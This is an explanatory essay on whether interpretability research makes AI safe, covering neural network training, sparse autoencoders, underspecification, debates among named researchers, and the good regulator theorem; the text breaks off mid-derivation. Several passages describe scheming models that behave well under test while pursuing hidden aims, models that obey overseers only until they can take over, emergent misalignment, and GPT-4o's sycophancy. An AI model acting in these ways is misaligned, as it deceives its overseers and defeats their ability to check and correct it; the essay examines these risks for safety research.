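# Is understanding how AI systems work the same as making them safe?

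## The question and the terms it needs

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use today are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers can build them without knowing how they work inside. AI safety is the field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm, and a good part of the field is research into what goes on inside the networks. Researchers disagree about how much that research contributes to safety. Some think a science of trained networks is the way to make them safe. Others regard safety as a separate engineering task that could succeed with little understanding of the network or fail despite a great deal of it.

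People on both sides use "understanding" and "safety" in several senses, and much of the argument depends on which sense they mean. The first term to define is "neural network."

### How a network comes to behave as it does

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after a step such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron that uses this step has the weights 2 and −1. Given the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and passes on 2. Given 1 and 5, it computes −3 and passes on 0. These outputs are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input.

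Training usually starts from random weights. For a language model, developers feed in text, and the network computes a probability for each possible next word. A formula called the loss gives a high score when the word that actually came next had a low probability. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and nudges the weight the other way:

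new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, states that this first stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others.

No one has to supply a reason for any weight in this procedure. A weight has its value because that value, together with all the others, lowered the loss. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers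 could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose.

So the makers of a network can print out every weight and recompute any output exactly, and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does. The arithmetic is complete, but it describes the network at the wrong level to explain its behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. That explanation would be true but wouldn't help someone who wants to know what the gears do. Labeling each neuron would not add up to an explanation either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

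### The vocabulary of looking inside

Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internals. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the algorithms a network has learned. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activations that represents something. In an image model, early layers may have features for edges and later layers for faces.

Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature being a direction across many neurons. To separate these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original list from those entries alone. One entry might be active for legal language and another for French. To measure how much information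 is lost, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and check how much its predictions worsen. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, in which the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary had evidently missed information that mattered a lot to GPT-4's predictions.

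A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. An essay of 2020, *Zoom In*, made the early case that one could find meaningful algorithms in the weights by tracing such connections. OpenAI gives a small worked example from a model trained on the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit registers which mark opened the string, carries that information forward past the text in between, and outputs the match. When the researchers removed the rest of the model, the circuit still did the task; when they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed at it. (They had forced most of the model's weights to zero during training, which makes circuits far easier to find than in an ordinary network.)

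A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher might record the activations for a thousand sentences in the past tense and a thousand in the present, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causes.

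Steering is an intervention that adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a model's activations, or subtracts one, to change the model's behaviour. For example, researchers can compute a vector by subtracting the average activations on rude replies from the average on polite ones. Adding this vector while the model writes may make its replies more polite.

### Same scores, different behaviour

Generalisation is how a network behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Some writers use the word more broadly. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes in-distribution generalisation, to new examples of the same kind as the training data, from out-of-distribution generalisation, to examples of a different kind. Standard tests measure only in-distribution generalisation.

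Their experiment shows the problem cleanly, though it is old and BERT, the language model they used, is tiny by present standards. They took one pre-trained BERT and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label on about 93% of the items. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%.

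D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This is like having fewer equations than unknowns. If x + y = 10, then x and y could be 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, but the two solutions give different values for x − y. The team found underspecification in medical imaging, predictions from health records and language processing. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, didn't change test scores but did change how the models behaved under harder tests.

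This may be less true of larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. The models diverged early in training, and then the larger ones converged again while the smaller ones never did. But agreement came more slowly and less reliably on infrequent words, so the result doesn't show that large models also agree on rare and strange inputs, where safety problems are likely to occur.

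Which of several equally good fits a model learns is not always a matter of luck. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies language models given further training on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Such a model can learn to misbehave only in that domain, or it can become broadly misaligned. Misalignment means pursuing aims or showing dispositions that the model's developers did not intend. The broad result turned out to be more stable and efficient. In the companion account, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the narrow version needed an added constraint during training, and the model reverted to the broad version when the researchers removed the constraint and continued training. Experts in a preregistered survey had not predicted that the effects of narrow training would spread at all.

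Researchers can sometimes tell which version training has produced without looking inside the network. McCoy and colleagues exposed the difference with better-chosen sentences, and D'Amour and colleagues used what they call stress tests. Both are black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. These methods work only if someone thinks of the right test.

### Three things called understanding

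Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. That is a sensible aim for a field but an awkward definition for this question, because if control is part of what "understanding" means, then understanding gives control by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. It is better to treat three abilities separately.

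**Predicting behaviour** means saying in advance what the network will do on a given input. This can sometimes be done without knowing the network's internals. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models followed a crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that the models will wrongly answer that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

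**Explaining the mechanism** means describing the internal process that turns a network's input into an output. The quotation-mark circuit is a narrow example, since knowing it would not tell you what the same model does with the rest of a program.

**Knowing what an intervention would do** means being able to predict how behaviour will change if someone alters the weights, the activations or the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a small language model that kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked for strongly active positions in the network and found some associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. They had an intervention that worked and a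 plausible explanation of why, but no account of how the model compares two numbers. Yudkowsky praised the work but remarked that the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial.

These abilities help one another, but a person can have one without another. The last can be weak even among specialists. Those in the survey on misalignment knew exactly what the intervention was but did not foresee its effect.

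### A safe model and a safe system

"Safety" can apply to a model, a system or the setting in which the system is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. The setting includes the people who use the system and the organisation that runs it.

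A system could be fairly safe even if its model would write malicious code for anyone who asked, as long as filters blocked most such requests and staff watched for the rest. It would be only fairly safe because, according to the Report, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. A well-behaved model could also be part of a dangerous system, such as one that lets it make payments with nobody checking for errors. Some faults of a model only appear in use. The Report cites a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

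Interpretability is primarily knowledge about models. Anyone who argues that it yields safety has to specify whether they mean the safety of the model or of the system it is part of. If they mean the system, they also have to explain how knowledge about the model makes the system safer.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Understanding is safety" can stand for at least three claims.

The *sufficiency claim* is that anyone who understood a network well would be able to make it safe. A network that its makers understood well but could not make safe would count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim because, they argue, being able to read what goes on inside a system does not let you arrange it as you like. They still urge philanthropists to spend a billion dollars on interpretability.

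The *necessity claim* holds that safety is impossible without understanding. A counterexample would be a system whose workings remained obscure but which had a good record or a good argument for its safety. The claim's plausibility depends largely on how much safety one requires. The Report notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, as mature safety-critical industries often must. Someone might accept that understanding is necessary for that kind of assurance but deny that a tool that drafts emails requires it.

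The *same-research claim* is that the work that best advances understanding is also the work that best advances safety. It is independent of the other claims. Even if understanding is necessary and sufficient for safety, the research people pursue out of curiosity might be the wrong research, or might come too late. Interpretability could also be the best use of the next year's money even if understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient.

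### Basic science, engineering and Pasteur

The same-research claim is a new case of an old dispute about science policy. Basic science is research whose immediate aim is explanation. Engineering aims to build something that meets a given requirement, and uses explanation where it helps. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, published a report that sharply separated the two. He argued that basic research is done without thought of practical ends but still drives technology, because discoveries pass from basic research to applied research, and then to development and production.

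Donald Stokes, a Princeton professor of politics, attacked this picture in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). Louis Pasteur doesn't fit on a single line from basic to applied research, because he wanted both to understand the fundamental process of disease and to stop anthrax in sheep and spoilage in wine. Stokes therefore classified research by two separate questions, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom to understand it, without a use in mind, so Stokes counted his work as pure basic research. Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting was pure applied research, because he pursued a use without seeking fundamental understanding. Pasteur pursued both, and Stokes called his work use-inspired basic research. Stokes gave no name to research that does neither.

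In a shorter piece, *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes also rejected the idea that knowledge flows in only one direction. He described scientific understanding and technical know-how as two loosely coupled paths. Technology often advances through design and tinkering without new science, and science often tries to explain things that exist only because engineers made them. His example is Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and gave the company the basis for valuable patents. Trained neural networks are also something scientists could study only after engineers had built them.

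Stokes sorts research into boxes by its motive, but motive is a poor guide to results. Bohr had no practical use in mind, yet his ideas, Stokes says, remade the world. Edison noticed a current in one of his evacuated bulbs, wrote it down and went back to work on the lamp. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to ask what the current was.

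## The argument that understanding gives control

Stokes's examples show that people can pursue explanation and practical use together, but not that whoever understands a thing can control it. The case for interpretability as safety research often depends on that stronger idea. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They write that many people assume a detailed account of a model's neurons and circuits would let researchers engineer it to behave as they wish under all conditions.

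Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A network's internal mechanism determines its behaviour.
2. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict the behaviour, even in conditions nobody has tested.
3. Someone who can predict what each change to a network would do, and can make those changes, can choose how it behaves.
4. Safety is the ability to choose how it behaves.

If every step holds, anyone who understands a network well can make it safe, which is the sufficiency claim. The necessity claim, that safety is impossible without understanding, does not follow. Similarly, even if everyone who takes a course passes the exam, some people may pass without taking it. To establish necessity, a proponent has to argue separately that nothing else gives reliable prediction or control.

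### What the proponents claim

The best-known advocates of interpretability mostly stop short of the full argument. Chris Olah, one of the first people to try to study the insides of neural networks systematically, comes closest. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, written by another researcher, describes Olah's thinking while he led an interpretability team at OpenAI, before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Olah hoped that developers would replace trial and error with deliberate design, using an understanding of why a model works to improve it and foresee its failures. He compared the usual practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges built that way may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one.

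Yet Olah ranked auditing above deliberate design as a benefit. In an audit, developers inspect a trained model before release and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. An auditor has to recognise a bad model but doesn't need to know how to design a good one. Olah also wanted to give models feedback during training on how they reached an answer, though he saw a risk that they would only learn to pass the inspection. His most unusual proposal was to use networks as microscopes. People would read off what a network had learned about the world and act on it themselves, so the network would never act. He doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Together, these proposals amount to the same-research claim. At most, Olah hoped that understanding would be sufficient for safety, and only through deliberate design.

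Diagnosis is also the main theme of *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wants an MRI scan for AI that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where it is vulnerable to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Researchers would scan a model, use various training methods to treat any problems, and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei rejects the sufficiency claim fairly plainly, writing that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, they would still face a gap between theory and practical value. He comes close to the necessity claim on deception, arguing that a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of its honesty. But he claims only that many of AI's risks would be much easier to address if models were interpretable,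 and he adds in a note that interpretability isn't the only tool.

Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses" might arrive sooner, in 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked more researchers to join the field at once.

The claim that understanding is necessary has firmer defenders. Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), considers humanity's prospects of aligning smarter-than-human AI (giving it the aims its developers intend) "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds. He thinks AI was a science when researchers were trying to develop a theory of cognition, but has since become the business of building huge networks and feeding them data. A defender in the comments likened machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine,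 whose practitioners had rules of thumb that worked but little idea why. The history is debatable, since researchers can now experiment on working systems, which the early theorists didn't have.

Timaeus, a research group that develops a mathematical theory of how networks learn, makes a more guarded version of the claim: "It is hard to align what you do not understand." It says that past a certain level of capability, further progress on safety may require progress on basic questions, such as how training data determines the algorithms a model learns. Timaeus also says that success would not guarantee safety, and that other areas of safety work would have to address more of the risk.

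Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes the most ambitious version of the claim that understanding AI systems and making them safe are the same research. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal opinion and not his team's, he argues for trying to understand networks fully. He says that knowing a mechanism can help researchers distinguish between hypotheses that look alike from outside, and that this knowledge can carry over to future systems that differ greatly from present ones. He concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but defends the attempt as a big gamble that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

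### From mechanism to prediction

A model's weights, its input and any random numbers used in picking words determine its output. What the model does in use therefore depends partly on what it encounters there. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught interpretability before turning against it, repeats an example of a system that consults a recipe book and does what the book says. You could understand this mechanism completely and still not know what the system would do until you had read the book. A language model that follows instructions it finds on web pages works partly in this way.

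Knowing a model's mechanisms helps most with prediction when its behaviour gives too little evidence. Anyone who could have seen which of the 100 copies of BERT relied on the crude rule about shared words, for instance, would not have needed the swapped sentences to tell them apart. Gao describes a more worrying case, a scheming model, which behaves well for now while pursuing hidden aims. In a test it may give the same answers as an honest model. He compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each printout rules out a few possibilities, but the picture that builds up can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who open one often find that they had been making several wrong assumptions.

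Inspecting a model may not reveal that it is deceptive, however. Segerie quotes a warning from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power needs no plan for seizing it, and might behave well simply because it has worked out that obeying an overseer is a good strategy while there is one. An inspector who looked for a plot would find none. This makes prediction harder but not impossible, since a full account of the model would include the reasoning that might lead to a plot. But it is a strong objection to the simpler method of listing a model's features and checking the list for sinister ones.

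Segerie also objects that a feature on such a list may not show that the model is dangerous. If a feature responds to guns, for example, the model may just be able to recognise a dangerous object. He adds that knowing how dangerous individual atoms are is little help in judging the danger of what someone assembles from them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, can be explained in an account short enough for people to hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. A short account has to leave something out, probably the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those are also cases in which a system is likely to do harm. Explaining only the part of the model that bears on the question at hand may not avoid the problem. A critic in the comments on Gao's essay argues that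 to be certain about that part, you would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes your answer. So far researchers have only partial explanations, and two experiments that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe show how these can fail when conditions change.

In a 2021 study, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared, and the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In a 2023 study, a team at Google DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. A slight change in the task's format made those components less effective, so other parts of the model must have been involved as well. Both explanations fitted new cases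 worse than the cases they came from. These results weaken the case for using incomplete explanations to predict behaviour in untested conditions, but not the case for using complete ones.

Future systems are the hardest case for safety methods that have only been tested on current ones. Gao argues that if people know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working, or they are at least more likely to get some warning before it fails. He compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault goes away. The critic who commented under his essay considers full understanding unattainable, but agrees that many of the research directions Gao favours are more likely to apply to very different systems.

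Soares is less hopeful, because good theories also fail outside the range in which people have tested them. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit but wrong for a craft travelling near the speed of light, and the early signs of this error were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares imagines testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, nobody can fully test a theory of an AI's cognition until the AI has a real opportunity to take over, and then the theory has to be right the first time. This doesn't refute Gao, who claims only that understanding improves the odds, but it does mean that even a very successful theory could not justify complete confidence when the AI first gets that opportunity,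 which is when Soares thinks confidence matters most.

People can also predict well without knowing a mechanism. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from records of a cycle of about 18 years, many centuries before anyone had a theory of gravity. Amodei himself remarks that people understand and sometimes control many systems, such as economies, at the level of principles but not in detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, arguing that because weather forecasters don't follow individual molecules, students of AI should also begin with large-scale regularities. But the Babylonian method worked because the Sun and Moon kept moving as they always had. If a second moon had appeared, the records would have been useless, but a theory of gravity would still have helped. Since regularities are enough when conditions resemble those already recorded, learning the mechanism is worth the effort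 when conditions are new.

A more modest argument for inspecting how AI systems work avoids most of these difficulties. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, grants that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system and observes that people who can also inspect it have more ways to check its reliability. Inspection only has to catch some faults that tests miss to be useful.

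### From prediction to control

Prediction gives control only to someone who has a way to intervene. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds, but they can't delay one. Developers can intervene in a neural network by changing any weight, activation or item of training data, but they may lack a way to work out which change to make.

Suppose a rule f takes a network's design x to its behaviour y. Predicting the behaviour means calculating f(x) from x, while controlling it means working backwards from the y you want to an x that produces it. Working backwards can be far harder, even when f is fully understood. It is easy to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but it takes longer to recover the two factors from 8,633, and for large enough numbers no ordinary computer can do it in a reasonable time. There may also be no x that gives the desired y, just as no two whole numbers greater than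 1 have a product of 97.

In the discussion beneath Segerie's essay, a commenter identified only as Richard argued that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside networks. Superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, are a good test of his view. They were in the news that summer because a Seoul start-up claimed that its material, LK-99, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Dozens of attempts to replicate the result failed (University of Illinois, 2023). Someone who wanted a superconductor that factories could easily produce might well begin by asking how superconductors work.

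Physicists had an excellent explanation of known superconductors but could not use it to work out which new compound to make. The first known superconductor was mercury, cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists explained superconductivity in the 1950s and won a Nobel Prize for it, but, as Big Think recounts, for decades nobody found a material that stayed superconducting above roughly 25 degrees on the same scale. Compounds that work above 77 degrees, and so outside specialised laboratories, arrived 75 years after the experiment with mercury, and physicists had no agreed theory of why they worked.

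Networks are easier to experiment on than compounds because a researcher can alter and test a copy of a model without making a new material each time. But a change that removes a danger may also remove something people want. Segerie's example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which could help it deceive its overseers. That knowledge probably includes features for the date, the place and the user's needs. Removing them would make the model safer in one respect but much less useful, so a company would be under pressure to keep them.

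People can also control something without understanding how it works. Farmers bred heavier cattle and better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew of genes, by choosing which animals and plants would reproduce. Training an AI is more like breeding than design, because it keeps whichever changes to the weights lower the loss. Breeders get the trait they select for, but they have much less control over which other traits come with it. Soares makes the same point about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced people who like ice cream and prefer it frozen. A farmer who dislikes the result can try again with the next generation, so how reassuring the example is depends on whether developers of powerful AI could also try again.

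Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that safety doesn't require mechanistic understanding. They recommend representation engineering, which, much like steering, strengthens or weakens patterns of activity spread across many neurons, such as a pattern associated with honesty. According to their article, the method has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has made them unlearn concepts that could serve harmful purposes. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he is describing his own work. The method also still controls a model by looking inside it. He and Gao disagree less about whether to look inside the network than about how finely one has to describe what is there. He even argues that Amodei's MRI analogy supports his view, because a scan shows which areas of the brain are associated with certain tasks but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

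### From control to safety

The last step treats safety as the ability to choose what a network does. Segerie's counterexample is the atomic bomb, which people fully understand but which is still dangerous, as a long list of near-accidents shows. His point holds even if a system's owners can make it do exactly what they choose, because they may choose badly or be in a race with others who do. He also reports an objection by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that a careful laboratory might inspect its model, find that it is dangerous and hold it back, only for a less careful laboratory to release a similar one.

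Understanding could make matters worse for a time. Soares expects that anyone who saw in detail how a large language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Untangling it might help people direct the model, but it would also make the model more capable, and he guesses that the gains in capability would come first. According to an account of his views, Olah took this objection seriously but reached the opposite conclusion. He agreed that interpretability probably speeds up AI. He thought it would do so mainly if design based on understanding beat automated search for better models. In that case, he expected the whole field to move to deliberate design, which he thought would help safety more than the extra speed hurt it. Neither man offers measurements, and they disagree about whether the gains in capability or safety would come first.

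Soares also argues that understanding would help regulators, apart from any help it gives in controlling a model. Regulators deciding which companies may build more powerful systems would hear one team say that its model rarely uses bad words, another that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third that it will have AIs monitor one another. Without a mature science, he argues, regulators can't tell a real solution from a false one. If several teams had detailed theories that had already predicted odd faults, regulators could at least follow the expert consensus. Even then, he isn't enthusiastic about relying on a bureaucracy, but he thinks a civilisation might survive it.

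### The argument from results

Sceptics also point to interpretability's track record, since an argument with weak steps could still lead to useful research. In 2023 Segerie complained that interpretability mostly explained things people had already discovered by other means. One of his examples is grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data suddenly starts getting new cases right after much more training. Researchers noticed the jump in test results before they looked for the mechanism. He thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He also said he had leaned towards overstating his claims to give readers something definite to argue with.

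Two years later Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns on more than a decade of work to be "roughly nonexistent". They cite saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so those maps can't have been showing what the model had learned. They also cite Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. DeepMind's researchers then gave the method a lower priority.

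Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford University, responds to the main objections to the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He answers the charge that networks are too complex to explain by noting that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have a harder job and are not discouraged. This reply is only partly convincing, because people built the training procedure, not the mechanism it produced. They can, however, rerun and alter a network at will, which no biologist can do with an animal. Potts also rejects the view that engineers can do without theory, saying that nobody would tell epidemiologists to ignore genetics.

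Potts also argues that the field has produced improvements. In 2013 two researchers used a new method of analysis to find an image classifier that outperformed its rivals. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of model. These successes show that analysis can lead to improvements, but most of his examples are improvements in performance. This fits Soares's prediction that capability would benefit first.

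Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. He wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or saw a warning in the model's internals. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses from outside. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become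 more adversarial.

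## What control theory says about needing a model

The claim that safety requires understanding would be much stronger if someone had proved that controlling a thing requires a model of it. Conant and Ashby believed they had proved something close to this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Both worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They wrote that designers of regulators had always treated building a model as optional, and that their theorem made it compulsory. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment. If they were right, anyone who wanted to control a neural network would have to model it first.

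### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on the state and the action. For a thermostat, S could be the temperature outside, R the heating and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy,

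H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. They assume that each state has a fixed probability and that the regulator can respond to the actual state. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state. In symbols, R = h(S) for some mapping h.

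A small example from *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* shows how the proof works. There are three equally likely states and three possible actions, with these outcomes:

| | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action r1 | z1 | z2 | z3 |
| Action r2 | z3 | z1 | z2 |
| Action r3 | z2 | z1 | z1 |

Suppose a regulator takes r2 in state s2 and r3 in state s3, so that both lead to z1, but in s1 it tosses a coin between r1 and r2. It gets z1 five times in six and z3 otherwise, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always took r1 in s1, it would get z1 every time and the entropy would be zero. More generally, whenever a regulator gets different outcomes from one state, shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common overall lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can still toss a coin between actions with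 the same outcome, such as r2 and r3 in state s2. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and a regulator without it takes only one action in each state.

In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from states to actions. John Wentworth, a researcher who later tried to repair the result, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that he had perhaps never seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary. A regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. The proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. The mapping can even give the same action in every state, in which case studying the regulator would teach you nothing about the system. "Good" is also a weak term, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would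 qualify.

Even a stronger theorem would not show that the people in charge need to understand the system or its regulator. Conant and Ashby's conclusion is about what the regulator contains. They allow that its model may have developed as the regulator was improved, without anyone deliberately building it, so its makers might understand the regulator as little as they understand the system.

### When a controller does need a model

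Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must contain a model in a fuller sense. Suppose a regulator receives information about a system, must store as little of it as possible, and is only later given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, any difference in what the information implies about the system will matter for at least one of them. The least the regulator can store while still acting optimally is then equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given that information. This is a real model, but the result depends on the variety of tasks, so it may not apply to a filter that only has to block requests for malicious code.

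Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information, but these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open without sensing anything or changing its state, yet an observer can still interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. A detective, by contrast, needs beliefs that change with the clues. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

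*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the 1970 theorem has inspired many people but is not immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

### The internal model principle

A more useful result about what a controller must contain comes from Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). They studied controllers that remove all error, even when the machine under control differs slightly from its specification. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, they proved that such a controller must measure the quantity it regulates and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and any changes in the target.

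The controller therefore has to model the source of the disturbance, which Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, calls the "exosystem" or outside world. A ship's autopilot that has to cancel the effect of regular waves needs a component that can oscillate at the waves' frequency. It does not need an exact model of the ship, though its designers have to know enough about the ship to keep the autopilot's corrections from making it unstable.

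Attempts to extend the internal model principle beyond linear systems have needed questionable assumptions. Wonham's general version assumes that regulation stays perfect even though the controller gets no outside signal while the error is zero. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* objected that this seemed to assume the conclusion, and the post's author largely agreed. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, also find one of the assumptions in an earlier nonlinear version hard to motivate. Eduardo Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that some extra condition is unavoidable, because a system whose output stays at zero whatever happens to it regulates perfectly without containing a model.

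### Controlling a system with two unknowns

A heater in a room shows how little a controller may need to know. Let y be the temperature of the room, u the setting of the heater, g the number of degrees that each unit of heating adds, and d the temperature the room would have without heating:

y = g·u + d

You know neither g nor d, but you have a thermometer and a target temperature r. At each step you measure the error, r − y, and correct the setting by a fixed fraction a of it:

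u(next) = u + a(r − y)

To find the next error, put the new setting into the first equation:

r − y(next) = r − g·u − a·g(r − y) − d = (1 − a·g)(r − y)
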